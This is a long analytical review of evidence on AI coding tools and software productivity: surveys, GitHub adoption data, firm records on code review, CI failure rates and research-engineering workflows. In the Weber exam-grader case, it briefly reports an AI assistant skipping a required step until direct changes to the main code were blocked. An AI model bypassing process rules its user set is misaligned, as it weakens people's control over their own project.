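Very large claims deserve more suspicion. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR examined seven people who reported, on two or more questions, at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work. It could inspect public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, though they may have overcorrected.

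The error from 2025 does not justify shrinking every survey figure by the same amount. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that collected both self-reports and field-experiment results from the same developers. Most of the relevant experiments also date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. Some of the gap between surveys and experiments is therefore due to progress in AI rather than overoptimism.

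## Evidence from GitHub on how much extra code is released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, from the lines they write to the software they release. It estimates that developers who adopt every kind of AI coding tool change 17.3 times as many lines of code as before but publish only 1.3 times as many releases. Most of the gain in lines of code clearly does not carry through to releases. It is harder to tell from these data how much of that gain was real to begin with, and whether human review is what stops it.

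### Comparing adopters with earlier developers

The economists distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Their figures for autocomplete come from people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents complete a whole task unsupervised on a remote machine, then submit a pull request.

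Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied confidential records of who used Copilot and when. For other companies' tools, the economists looked for traces in public code. For example, Claude Code reads a settings file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer's first change to one shows roughly when they started using the tool. Demirer and Musolff work as paid research consultants for Microsoft, as they disclose on the National Bureau of Economic Research's page for *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Even so, the paper reports a smaller increase in commits among users of Copilot's interactive agent (43%) than among users of Claude Code (199%).

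Each adopter is paired with a developer who never visibly used these tools and was active on the same date one year earlier. For example, a developer who took up Claude Code on 10 June 2025 might be paired with someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. Developers from 2025 would have been worse partners because many were probably using AI in private. The estimated effect is the change in the adopter's weekly output minus the change in the partner's, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimentation is over.

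Measuring the effect of autonomous agents requires a different method, because most of their users also use interactive agents. The economists credit the autonomous agent with the changes it submits itself and credit interactive agents with any rise in the developer's other output.

### Gains at each stage

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of the baseline |
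|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 |

The last column adds the three gains to the original level. For lines of code, that is 1 + 2.28 + 7.41 + 6.58 = 17.3. No single group of developers went through all three steps. If the people who adopted agents already had autocomplete, the gains should multiply instead, which would give about 49 times as many lines but only 1.3 times as many releases.

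Autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves, so the 1.3 combines only autocomplete and interactive agents. When a developer publishes software that includes an autonomous agent's work, the release counts towards the figure for interactive agents.

These figures all average each developer's percentage change, so occasional contributors count as much as full-time programmers. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Among actual users of interactive agents, commits rose more than tenfold for the least active tenth of developers and by 12% for the most active tenth. The busiest quarter had made about three quarters of all commits before adoption. Releases did not rise among the tenth who released most often. These developers' total output therefore probably grew by less than the table suggests.

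### Whether AI caused the gains

Developers may choose to adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, when their output would have risen anyway. Choosing partners who were active on the same date removes some of this bias, and adopters and partners followed similar trends before adoption. The gains also last for the full 30 weeks.

Better evidence comes from developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their extra commits declined and then levelled off during 2025, but rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in late November. Developers' enthusiasm for new projects wouldn't explain a rise that coincided with a model release. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model did not change in the period studied, showed no such rise.

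Demirer, Musolff and Yang also compare their autocomplete result with the company experiments by Cui and colleagues, which found a 26% rise in pull requests. The comparable figure on GitHub is the 11% rise in pull requests, rather than the 36% rise in commits. The experiments' margin of error is wide enough that their result is compatible with an 11% rise.

As a further check, the economists applied the same method to two tools without AI. One was GitHub Pro, a paid subscription. The other was Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run and leaves a file in public code much as Claude Code does. A burst of activity followed the adoption of each tool but soon faded. In the long run, GitHub Pro had no detectable effect on commits, while Docker users made 23% more. Even if all of that 23% were bias, interactive agents would still raise commits by 86%. When the effects are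 measured in raw numbers of commits, the Docker effect disappears and the AI effects remain.

The result for releases is much less certain. Docker users published 12% more releases, compared with 10% more for autocomplete users and 20% more for users of interactive agents. The economists write that Docker and GitHub Pro have much smaller effects than AI at every stage, but Docker's effect on releases is larger than autocomplete's. Subtracting Docker's 12% from the agents' 20%, as the economists do for commits, leaves about 8%, with a margin of error that includes zero. This estimate is pessimistic, since Docker probably does help people release software. The study gives strong evidence that agents increase coding activity but only moderate evidence that they increase releases.

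### The layered model and the estimate of 0.25

The economists explain why the gains shrink using their model of production in stages, where people at each stage add their own effort to what arrives from the previous one. AI can make that effort more productive, as autocomplete does for writing lines of code. It can also do the work of a stage itself, with people checking it, as when an autonomous agent opens a pull request.

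In this model, autocomplete helps only with the first stage. Interactive agents write lines and files, and help somewhat with commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents do everything up to the pull request. No tool helps directly with the last two stages, projects and releases.

The economists infer the elasticity of substitution, σ, from autocomplete alone, because autocomplete enters at a single point. They assume that σ and θ, the sensitivity of a stage to what comes from upstream, are the same at every stage. They then put autocomplete's 228% gain in lines of code into the pass-through formula for fixed staff and look for the values of σ and θ that best reproduce the gains at the other five stages. A lower θ shrinks the gain at every stage, while a lower σ concentrates the loss in the first step. The gain falls from 228% for lines to 51% for files and then declines more slowly, so the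 best fit has a low σ of 0.25, with θ at 0.75.

The table compares the measured gains with those the formula gives at these values. Each calculation uses the measured gain in lines of code and assumes that the tool helps only with writing code.

| Gain in | Autocomplete, measured / formula | Interactive agents, measured / formula | Docker, measured / formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% / 54% | 187% / 58% | 68% / 52% |
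| Commits | 36% / 30% | 109% / 32% | 23% / 29% |
| Pull requests | 11% / 19% | 65% / 20% | 22% / 19% |
| Projects | 14% / 13% | 26% / 13% | 4% / 13% |
| Releases | 10% / 9% | 20% / 9% | 12% / 9% |

The formula greatly underestimates the gains from interactive agents. The economists attribute the gap to these agents also helping with later stages, which fits how people use them. At the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, so the rest of the 20% gain would have to come from help with those stages.

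For the same reason, a tool that enters at a later stage should raise releases more. At the fitted values, doubling the lines of code raises releases by 8%, while doubling the pull requests raises them by 25%, because the gain in pull requests passes through only two more stages instead of five. Autonomous agents are an example of a tool that enters later. They raise pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, as expected of a tool that opens pull requests itself.

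The estimate of σ = 0.25 is much less certain than the decline it is meant to explain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang call their production function "highly stylized" and the exercise suggestive, and they give no margin of error for σ. The low value depends almost entirely on the steep drop from lines to files. If the calculation starts from files instead, σ = 1 with a θ of about 0.65 fits the remaining gains as well as σ = 0.25 does. The difference matters a great deal because the speedup has no ceiling at σ = 1.

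The Docker column raises another doubt, because Docker writes no code, yet its gains shrink in much the same way, and the formula fitted to autocomplete reproduces them fairly well. Lines of code may increase more than releases whenever developers become more active, with or without AI.

The figures for individual tools also vary more than a single σ and θ would imply. People who adopted Codex opened 62% more pull requests of their own but published no more releases than before. People who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent opened 67% more and published 38% more releases. The two groups may work on different kinds of projects, in which case pass-through depends on the project as well as the tool.

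A June 2026 blog review of *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* is sceptical of treating software work as a neat production line, pointing out that one commit routinely changes fifty files. The reviewer instead applies Amdahl's law, treating the gain in commits as the task speedup and the gain in releases as the overall speedup. This gives an accelerated share of the work of 35% for autocomplete, 32% for interactive agents and 36% for all the tools together. A 35% share limits the overall speedup to a factor of 1.53.

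This share is plausible, since it lies within the range from time-use studies, but its consistency across tools depends on using commits to measure the task speedup. If lines of code are used instead, the share is 13% for autocomplete, 19% for interactive agents and 24% for all the tools. Neither version fits the law exactly, because with fixed proportions commits could not rise faster than releases, and they rose much faster. Either each commit is now less valuable, or extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work.

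### What the counts leave out

Lines of code are the least reliable of these measures. Before adopting autocomplete, developers in the 2022 group changed an average of 42,000 lines a week, more than anyone could type, while the median developer changed about 2,200. A few huge changes, such as copying in a library or regenerating files automatically, can dominate the average. Agents also tend to write wordier code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang accept that this may inflate the counts of lines and files, but not of commits or releases. They also reject the explanation that AI users just split their work into smaller commits, because lines per commit did not fall.

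Release counts have the opposite problem, because releases can get bigger. A team that publishes a new version every second Friday will probably keep that schedule when it codes faster and put more into each version. Pull requests rose to 2.5 times the baseline and releases to 1.3 times, so there are now nearly twice as many pull requests per release. If each pull request were as useful as before, output would also have risen to 2.5 times the baseline, and the release count would miss most of the increase. That estimate is too high, because the study counts all opened pull requests, including those that are never merged.

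The economists' method of counting releases can also understate or overstate the speedup. Each week, they take the projects a developer has recently worked on and count those that published at least one release. Two releases of one project in a week count once, which hides some speedup. But a developer who contributes to more projects appears to release more, even if no project releases any faster. Developers worked on 26% more projects with interactive agents, so this could explain much of the 20%.

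The release figures exclude people who published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. This leaves only about 12% of the agent adoptions. The study therefore excludes anyone who used AI to finish and publish their first piece of software, which may be one of AI's larger benefits.

More releases do not necessarily mean better software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* does not measure quality directly, and it counts a release that repairs faulty AI-written code the same as one that adds a feature. The blog post *AI Is still making code worse* describes a Carnegie Mellon study of software projects that adopted the editor Cursor, with data up to mid-2025. In those projects, code generation sped up only briefly, while code quality kept getting worse.

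Release counts also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), a post by the research company Answer.AI, reports that packages of reusable Python code created after ChatGPT's launch had 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014. But the increase began in 2019, and the post suggests that tools for automatic testing and publishing are just as likely a cause as AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang avoid most of this long-run trend by matching adopters with developers from only a year earlier.

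Public code is also a poor sample of company software. In November 2025, 76% of the people who used autonomous agents did so only in private projects, according to GitHub's internal records. The economists find it reassuring that public projects account for 73% of agent activity among the users they can identify, but that figure doesn't cover the majority of users, who are outside the sample. A company that runs a website may also update it every day without publishing a release on GitHub. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also finds incomplete pass-through in the records of 718 firms, so the general pattern isn't confined to public code.

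LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026), a trade-press article, concludes from the 741% and 20% figures that AI merely keeps developers busier. But 20% more releases would benefit anyone who wants the software. The study doesn't record how many hours developers worked, so it can't show whether the increase came from working faster or working longer.

### More apps, but no more use

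Individual developers' gains should eventually lead to more software for the public. In early 2025, the numbers of merged pull requests and new projects across GitHub both rose above their earlier trends, and pull requests accelerated more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang then looked at four marketplaces where people get software.

| Marketplace | New apps per month before | New apps per month by spring 2026 |
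|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000, from 2023 to early 2025 | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, after years of decline | about 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | about 5,000 in 2023 | about 13,000 |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | fewer than 1,000 | no acceleration |

New apps in Apple's store at least doubled, and releases on GitHub rose 30%. The two figures are consistent because the GitHub data track established developers, while the store also includes apps from newcomers who could not have built one before. The Chrome figures began to rise in 2024, before coding agents spread, so agents can't have caused all of that increase.

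Other kinds of software show less growth. *So where are all the AI apps?* finds no lasting surge in new Python packages after ChatGPT's launch, and attributes occasional spikes to spam and malware. But Python packages are mostly components for other programmers, so a boom in finished apps might not show up in package counts.

The economists also added up the use of each month's new apps over their first three months, measured by ratings in Apple's store and downloads in Google's and Chrome's. Total use was flat or falling in all three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

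Demirer, Musolff and Yang go too far in concluding that this rules out the main ways the extra apps could have benefited consumers, including by matching people with niche products that suit them better. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. An app for one school's timetable can also be worth making even if it never gets ten ratings.

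They offer two explanations for the flat totals. One is that AI makes it easier to write and publish an app but not to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want, so many of the new apps aren't good enough to attract anyone. This would be another case of scarce human work limiting the gain from faster coding. The other is that people's attention is limited and app stores can promote only so many products, so twice as many apps may just compete for the same users. The data can't show how much each explanation contributes, and three months may be too short for a new app to attract users.

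The second explanation, a shortage of demand, could apply to GitHub as well. A volunteer who maintains a small tool has no reason to publish more often if users aren't asking for anything new. The study doesn't measure time spent on review. Its evidence for a human bottleneck is the shrinking gains, which a shortage of demand could also produce.

In an interview with Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people for merging, releasing and maintaining software. That would help if human work is delaying good software. But if users already have as many apps as they want, it would mostly produce more unused apps.

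## Company records on review, testing and coordination

Internal company records can show how long engineers spend reviewing code and whether it ever reaches customers, which public code on GitHub doesn't show. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential data but not for scientific content.

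### Firms that adopted AI at different dates

The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including commits, calendar entries and progress on Jira tasks, from roughly 700,000 workers at 718 firms. Chen and Stratton compare the change in a firm's output after it adopts an AI tool with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair if output in the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates are partly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and small trials take much longer at some firms than at others. The comparison would still be biased if firms tended to adopt agents during a wider overhaul of how they work.

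After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. Older AI assistants raised these measures by 12%, 9% and 5%, and of these smaller increases, only the one in commits was statistically significant. The averages include engineers who never used the tools, which partly explains why they are lower than the gains of individual adopters on GitHub.

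Chen and Stratton measure finished work by the number of Jira issues and "epics" resolved. Engineers close an issue once its code is running in production, and an epic is a whole feature or project. Both measures rose slightly after adoption, but neither significantly. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether issues had become larger, as releases on GitHub may have, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

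A firm could also use faster coding to reduce its staff instead of producing more software. Total employment did not fall by more than 2.9%, but the estimate for engineers is less precise, and their number could have fallen by as much as 13.8%. If a firm had 10% fewer engineers and resolved as many issues as before, each engineer would be resolving 11% more. The August data are therefore consistent with a modest gain per engineer.

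### The November revision

A revised version from November 2026 includes data up to August 2026 and reports larger effects. The November figures here come from the summary in Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
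| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | not significant, at most +12% | +14%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | longer | +56% |
| Comments per change | more | +39% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the maximum from August. Agents improved between the two versions, and firms had more practice with them, so the true effect may have grown. But the set of firms also changed, and the new estimate could easily be a few points too high because it is only borderline significant.

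If the figures are right, finished work grew a little over a third as much as pull requests did. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a slightly lower ratio for interactive agents when it compared growth in releases with growth in pull requests on GitHub.

The November version also estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. In the example week, with 12 hours of coding and 5 of review, that is 2.7 hours less coding and 2.2 hours more review. The extra review would take up about four fifths of the time that agents free.

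Since firms also resolved 14% more issues, each issue took 32% less coding labour and 26% more review labour. If everything else in the example week stayed the same per issue, 40 hours of work would now take 37.5, a speedup of 1.07. Without the extra review it would be 1.11. By this rough calculation, extra review cancels about a third of the saving. The gain is small mainly because coding was only 30% of the week to begin with and takes only a third less time per issue. (The measured 14% is higher than 7%, perhaps because agents also shorten debugging, or just because of statistical error.)

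### Why review slows down

The simplest reason is that reviewers receive more pull requests. A reviewer who was busy 80% of the time could not handle 36% more requests at the same pace. Firms moved labour into review, but waits still rose. According to Woodruff, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews lasted 58.5% longer. Both increases exceed the 56.1% increase in the total, so they presumably come from separate estimates and are less exact than they appear.

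Reviews took longer but did not require much more work from reviewers. Review labour rose 43% while pull requests rose 36%, so labour per pull request rose only about 6%. Most of the extra time was probably spent waiting for the author to make corrections or for the reviewer to return to them.

The second reason is that drafts seem to have got worse. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, reports that reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests did not get larger. Reviewers may also have become stricter. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that after AI-generated commits caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule would slow review even if the average draft were as good as before.

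Reviewers' accounts of draft quality are mixed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, is based on 24 interviews and a survey at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of the respondents who compared the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain a change, and 26% said less often. Respondents also reported that subtly incorrect code had become more common and that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become rarer. They were evenly split on whether authors showed less evidence of testing. Agents seem to write better descriptions than many people do, but the author may still not understand the code.

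This also makes it harder for reviewers to decide how closely to read a change. They used to skim changes from colleagues with a good record. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's code, because nobody knows how much the author contributed.

Some of the extra review is probably design work that used to happen earlier. In the survey, 44% of respondents said authors now discuss design with them less before submitting code, while 20% disagreed. One interviewee's team reviews the design and the code in a single pull request to shorten the cycle. For such a team, the added review time overstates the time lost, because the team no longer holds some earlier meetings.

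The third reason is that few people know any given part of the code. In the November data, reviewers already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior engineer on a project could approve changes, and that this person looked at the junior's work about once a week. Hiring ten more engineers would not shorten that wait until one of them had learned the code and received permission to approve changes.

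### The simulation to 2031

Chen and Stratton use a model of software production to project their results forward. If review keeps its present pace, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%.

The first scenario resembles Amdahl's law with a speedup limit of 1.58, which corresponds to AI accelerating 37% of the work. That share is plausible for coding plus some related work. The second scenario is harder to reconcile with how engineers spend their time, because AI would have to speed up at least 77% of the work for output to rise to 4.41 times its original level. Coding and review take up 17 of the 40 hours in the example week, so making both instantaneous would give a speedup of only 1.74.

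The 341% figure can therefore be right only if design, coordination and deployment also become faster, or if firms can largely replace them with more code and review. The simulation is more useful as evidence that slow review could greatly limit the speedup than as a forecast of what fast review would achieve.

### Whether AI review removes the limit

In the November data, people still did most of the reviewing and commenting, even though 79% of the firms had already adopted AI review tools.

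In the *Level Up!* survey of 2,590 developers, those who used AI for review had, if anything, slightly more trouble keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't, perhaps because long queues had led them to try it. Yet 68% of respondents said AI had made their reviews faster, 11% said slower, and 78% thought it had improved review quality. Both can be true if pull requests grew in number and size faster than reviewing sped up. Among developers who could compare, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said easier.

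The comparison also lacks a group without AI review, so the survey can't show how long respondents' queues would be if nobody had it. An AI bot had already commented on pull requests for 93% of respondents, so even those who never used AI themselves may have received drafts with fewer simple mistakes. Only 9% of those invited responded, and the company's heaviest reviewers may have been too busy to answer.

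AI replaced some human review at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output. According to company records in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level by April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

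The number of reviews with human comments grew by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers, so each person commented about as much as before. AI reviews and approvals without comments covered most of the additional code. The company had stopped requiring people to review every change closely, rather than making close review much faster.

It found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after an AI-written change. Woodruff reports a similar result from Chen and Stratton's firms, where bug reports per developer did not change significantly. These measures don't capture outages or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. Still, the company's experience suggests at least some human review was unnecessary, or that AI could do it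 well enough.

Several companies that sell review or analytics tools report larger benefits. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), another AI-written article, cites Atlassian's study of its own reviewer in more than 1,900 code repositories. The median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8%, and people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. Jellyfish gave 18 of its own engineers an AI reviewer and reports that their pull requests more than doubled, although they did not write more code. If so, each pull request contained less than half as much code on average. Smaller changes are easier to review, but the increase in pull requests does not mean the engineers did twice as much work.

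The software industry's surveys are no more independent. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools. Among respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More respondents said review had slowed down since they adopted AI coding tools (38%) than said it had sped up (25%). CodeRabbit benefits from the first result, but the second does little to promote AI review.

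### Testing and deployment

A change that passes review still has to work with everyone else's code. Google's DORA research programme, which studies how organisations deliver software, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its report *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). More than 80% believed that AI had made them more productive. Google sells AI coding tools.

Harvey (2025) reports in *DORA 2025* that adopting AI was associated with higher throughput but often with lower stability. Stability means roughly how rarely a release fails or needs urgent repair. Teams with loosely coupled systems, whose parts they can change and release separately, gained from AI if they also got quick feedback from tests. Google Cloud (2025) reports that teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes gained little or nothing.

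This pattern fits Amdahl's law, since tightly coupled teams do more testing and coordination per line of code. But teams with loosely coupled systems may also have newer software and better engineers. The survey ran in June and July 2025, before the strongest coding agents appeared, so it can't show whether later agents cause fewer failures or help teams repair them faster.

More recent records come from CircleCI, which runs build and test pipelines for other companies. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, summarises CircleCI's figures for 28.7 million pipeline runs. At the median team, activity on feature branches, where engineers develop changes separately, grew by 15% in a year. Activity on the main branch, the shared version from which teams usually release, fell by 7%. Average activity across all teams rose by 59%, so a minority of very active teams must account for most of the growth.

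Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years and below CircleCI's benchmark of 90%. If teams repeat each failed run until it passes, and every attempt has the same chance of success, they need an average of 1.41 runs per change, 27% more than the 1.11 they would need at the benchmark rate. Someone usually has to find the fault between attempts, and their time costs more than the machine time. An interviewee in *Level Up!* could produce five pull requests a day but then had to answer comments, restart builds and watch each one until it merged.

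Build pipelines can also become a bottleneck. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites a talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic. Writing code and tests rarely slows down Fung's team any more, but verification, review and security do. Fung singled out the build systems that have to process all the additional code. A firm can ease at least part of this bottleneck by buying more machines.

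### A large organisation tries to speed up every stage

*Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Microsoft. The researchers observe that even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity brings only modest end-to-end gains, and call this an Amdahl's law effect. They don't measure those gains separately, so this is an expert judgement rather than an estimate of p. They respond by building AI tools for all the other stages.

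One tool, Hotspan, looks for parts of a system worth improving and sets up a test of whether a change helps. Another, Darwin, has tens or hundreds of agents propose changes, test them and build on the best ones. Other agents imitate expert reviewers, using guidance drawn from past reviews, so authors can deal with likely objections before a person reads the code. Other tools investigate failures after release.

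In deployments covering tens of code repositories, Pavlenko and colleagues report three times the engineering efficiency of ordinary coding agents. Those agents already write code quickly, so the gain supports the view that the other stages had been limiting them. But the tools handle only tasks with a measurable goal, such as making a database answer queries faster. Deciding whether customers need a new feature is much harder to automate because there is no test for it.

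Even within this narrow field, Pavlenko and colleagues call review a mostly open challenge, and they have only anecdotal evidence that the imitation experts shorten it. They would like to run each new version alongside the live system on a copy of real user traffic, which would reveal errors and slowdowns that ordinary tests miss. Setting this up still takes a lot of manual work because it involves private data and essential infrastructure.

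### When one person does everything

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a project with almost no coordination. Weber, who teaches software engineering, built an exam-grading program without writing any code by hand. Because Weber was the developer, the user and the grading expert, Weber could judge each version within minutes, without scheduling a meeting or waiting for approval. Weber built the first version in three working days and used it to grade 324 answers from 27 students.

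The short loop changed how Weber settled requirements. One feature, a report for students, met its specification but was not useful, because the specification asked for checkboxes and students needed readable explanations. Two revisions fixed it, each taking minutes. Writing a better specification in advance would have taken longer than building the wrong report and looking at it.

Evaluation still limited progress. Four features passed all the automated tests and then failed in real use. In one case, the browser blocked a document preview. In another, the language model ran out of room for its answer and the program displayed nothing. The tests had used stand-ins for the browser and the model, so they could not catch either fault. The worst defect, which made edits to one exam appear in another, went undetected through several hundred tests until a person noticed it on the screen. The first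 deployment to a server revealed four more problems.

The AI assistant also skipped a required step until Weber made it impossible to change the main version of the code directly. Such controls take time to build, but a team can reuse them for later changes.

Weber and colleagues did not record how many hours went into coding and how many into checking, so their claim that evaluation became the main constraint is a judgement from experience. Their evidence also comes from one small program of about 9,000 lines. But the case helps to separate the limits set by coordination from those set by evaluation. The project had no handovers, approval queues or disagreements about requirements, and it went very fast, but someone still had to try the software under real conditions and decide whether it did its job.

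### Limits that a firm could reorganise away

Approval rules are the easiest limit to change. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review at the software company Assembled rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted coding agents. The company then built an automatic reviewer that approves low-risk changes. Wang, who co-founded Assembled, calls the early results very promising. CodeRabbit also releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review, its chief executive told Kerner.

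This works only if a firm can tell which changes are risky. In the survey that CodeRabbit sponsored, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, because a one-line change to a payment system can be more dangerous than a thousand lines for an internal tool.

Firms can also ask authors to do more before requesting a review. In *Level Up!*, developers rated this among the most helpful strategies, and Pipeline Mag reports that 69% of the respondents who were asked already had authors run an AI review first. Nobody in the study measured whether doing more before review shortened the queue. It moves some of the work from reviewers to authors, which reduces the total work if authors or their agents can find the same faults with less effort. It also reduces waiting, because an author can fix a fault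 at once instead of a day later.

Deeper changes take longer. The company with the mandate needed ten months to double its pull requests per developer, even with unlimited AI budgets. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. A firm can split an old, tightly coupled system into parts that teams can test and release separately, but this is itself a large engineering project that may take years.

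In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic was studying its own customers, who are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most firms. Still, the result suggests that measurements taken soon after adoption understate the eventual gain. Eastwood also reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect better AI to relieve some current bottlenecks.

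Other limits come from the work itself. Some faults appear only when many people use a program at once, and a new feature may need weeks of use before anyone knows whether it helps. Better simulations and faster prototypes can shorten this testing, but they can't replace all of it. A firm could reasonably release a shop's wish list first and repair it later, but doing the same with the payment system would be reckless.

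Knowledge of the code lies in between. A firm can train more reviewers, write down what its experts know and let AI explain unfamiliar code. In *Level Up!*, 79% of those asked about their use of AI for review used it to understand pull requests. But engineers also learn a system by writing and reviewing it. One interviewee was reluctant to automate review because they saw it as the main way to understand what was happening in the product. A firm that hands both coding and review to AI may end up with fewer people able to judge the risky changes it still sends to humans.

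## What AI research engineers do besides coding

Research engineers write and run the code for machine-learning experiments, training runs and the systems that support them. Much of this is ordinary software work, but the aim is usually to answer a question rather than to release a product. For example, to test whether a language model learns faster when it is trained on easy texts before hard ones, someone has to write a program that sorts the texts, train one model on the sorted texts and another on the same texts in random order, and compare the two.

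| Step | In this example | What it mainly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Suspecting that the order matters | A little staff time |
| Experiment design | Choosing the size of the models and a measure of success | Staff time |
| Code | Writing the sorting program | Staff time |
| Run | Training both models | Computing power and calendar time |
| Debugging | Finding out why training crashed or the scores look odd | Staff time, and computing power for each new attempt |
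| Analysis | Judging whether the difference is real | Staff time |
| Decision | Dropping the idea, changing it or trying it on a larger model | A little staff time |

Every step takes some calendar time, but a run can go on for days while nobody works on it.

Researchers often have to go back a step. If the model trained on sorted texts turns out worse, the cause may be the idea or a fault in the sorting program. Finding out which may take a smaller experiment with its own design, code and run. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes such nested loops, based on interviews with researchers. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a complex training method.

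### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen, of the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four had helped develop large language models, at leading companies or in open-source projects. The work they all described fell into six groups of tasks: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen counts most coding and debugging as part of designing experiments.

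Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, though these seemed to take little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took much more. One interviewee put debugging at about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. At that rate, if coding and debugging together fill half of a researcher's time, writing code takes only 15% of it. An AI that writes code instantly but can't debug it would then speed up the researcher's work by a factor of at most 1.18. An AI that also debugs instantly would speed it up by a factor of at most 2.

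All eight interviewees expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Owen also rates monitoring training runs as relatively easy to automate. It was unclear from the interviews how easy it would be to automate detailed planning, making existing code more efficient, or organising a training run across many chips.

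The interviewees disagreed more about how much automation would help. Two expected agents to carry out whole experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Two expected only a modest effect, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected agents to be useful assistants but to fully automate few tasks.

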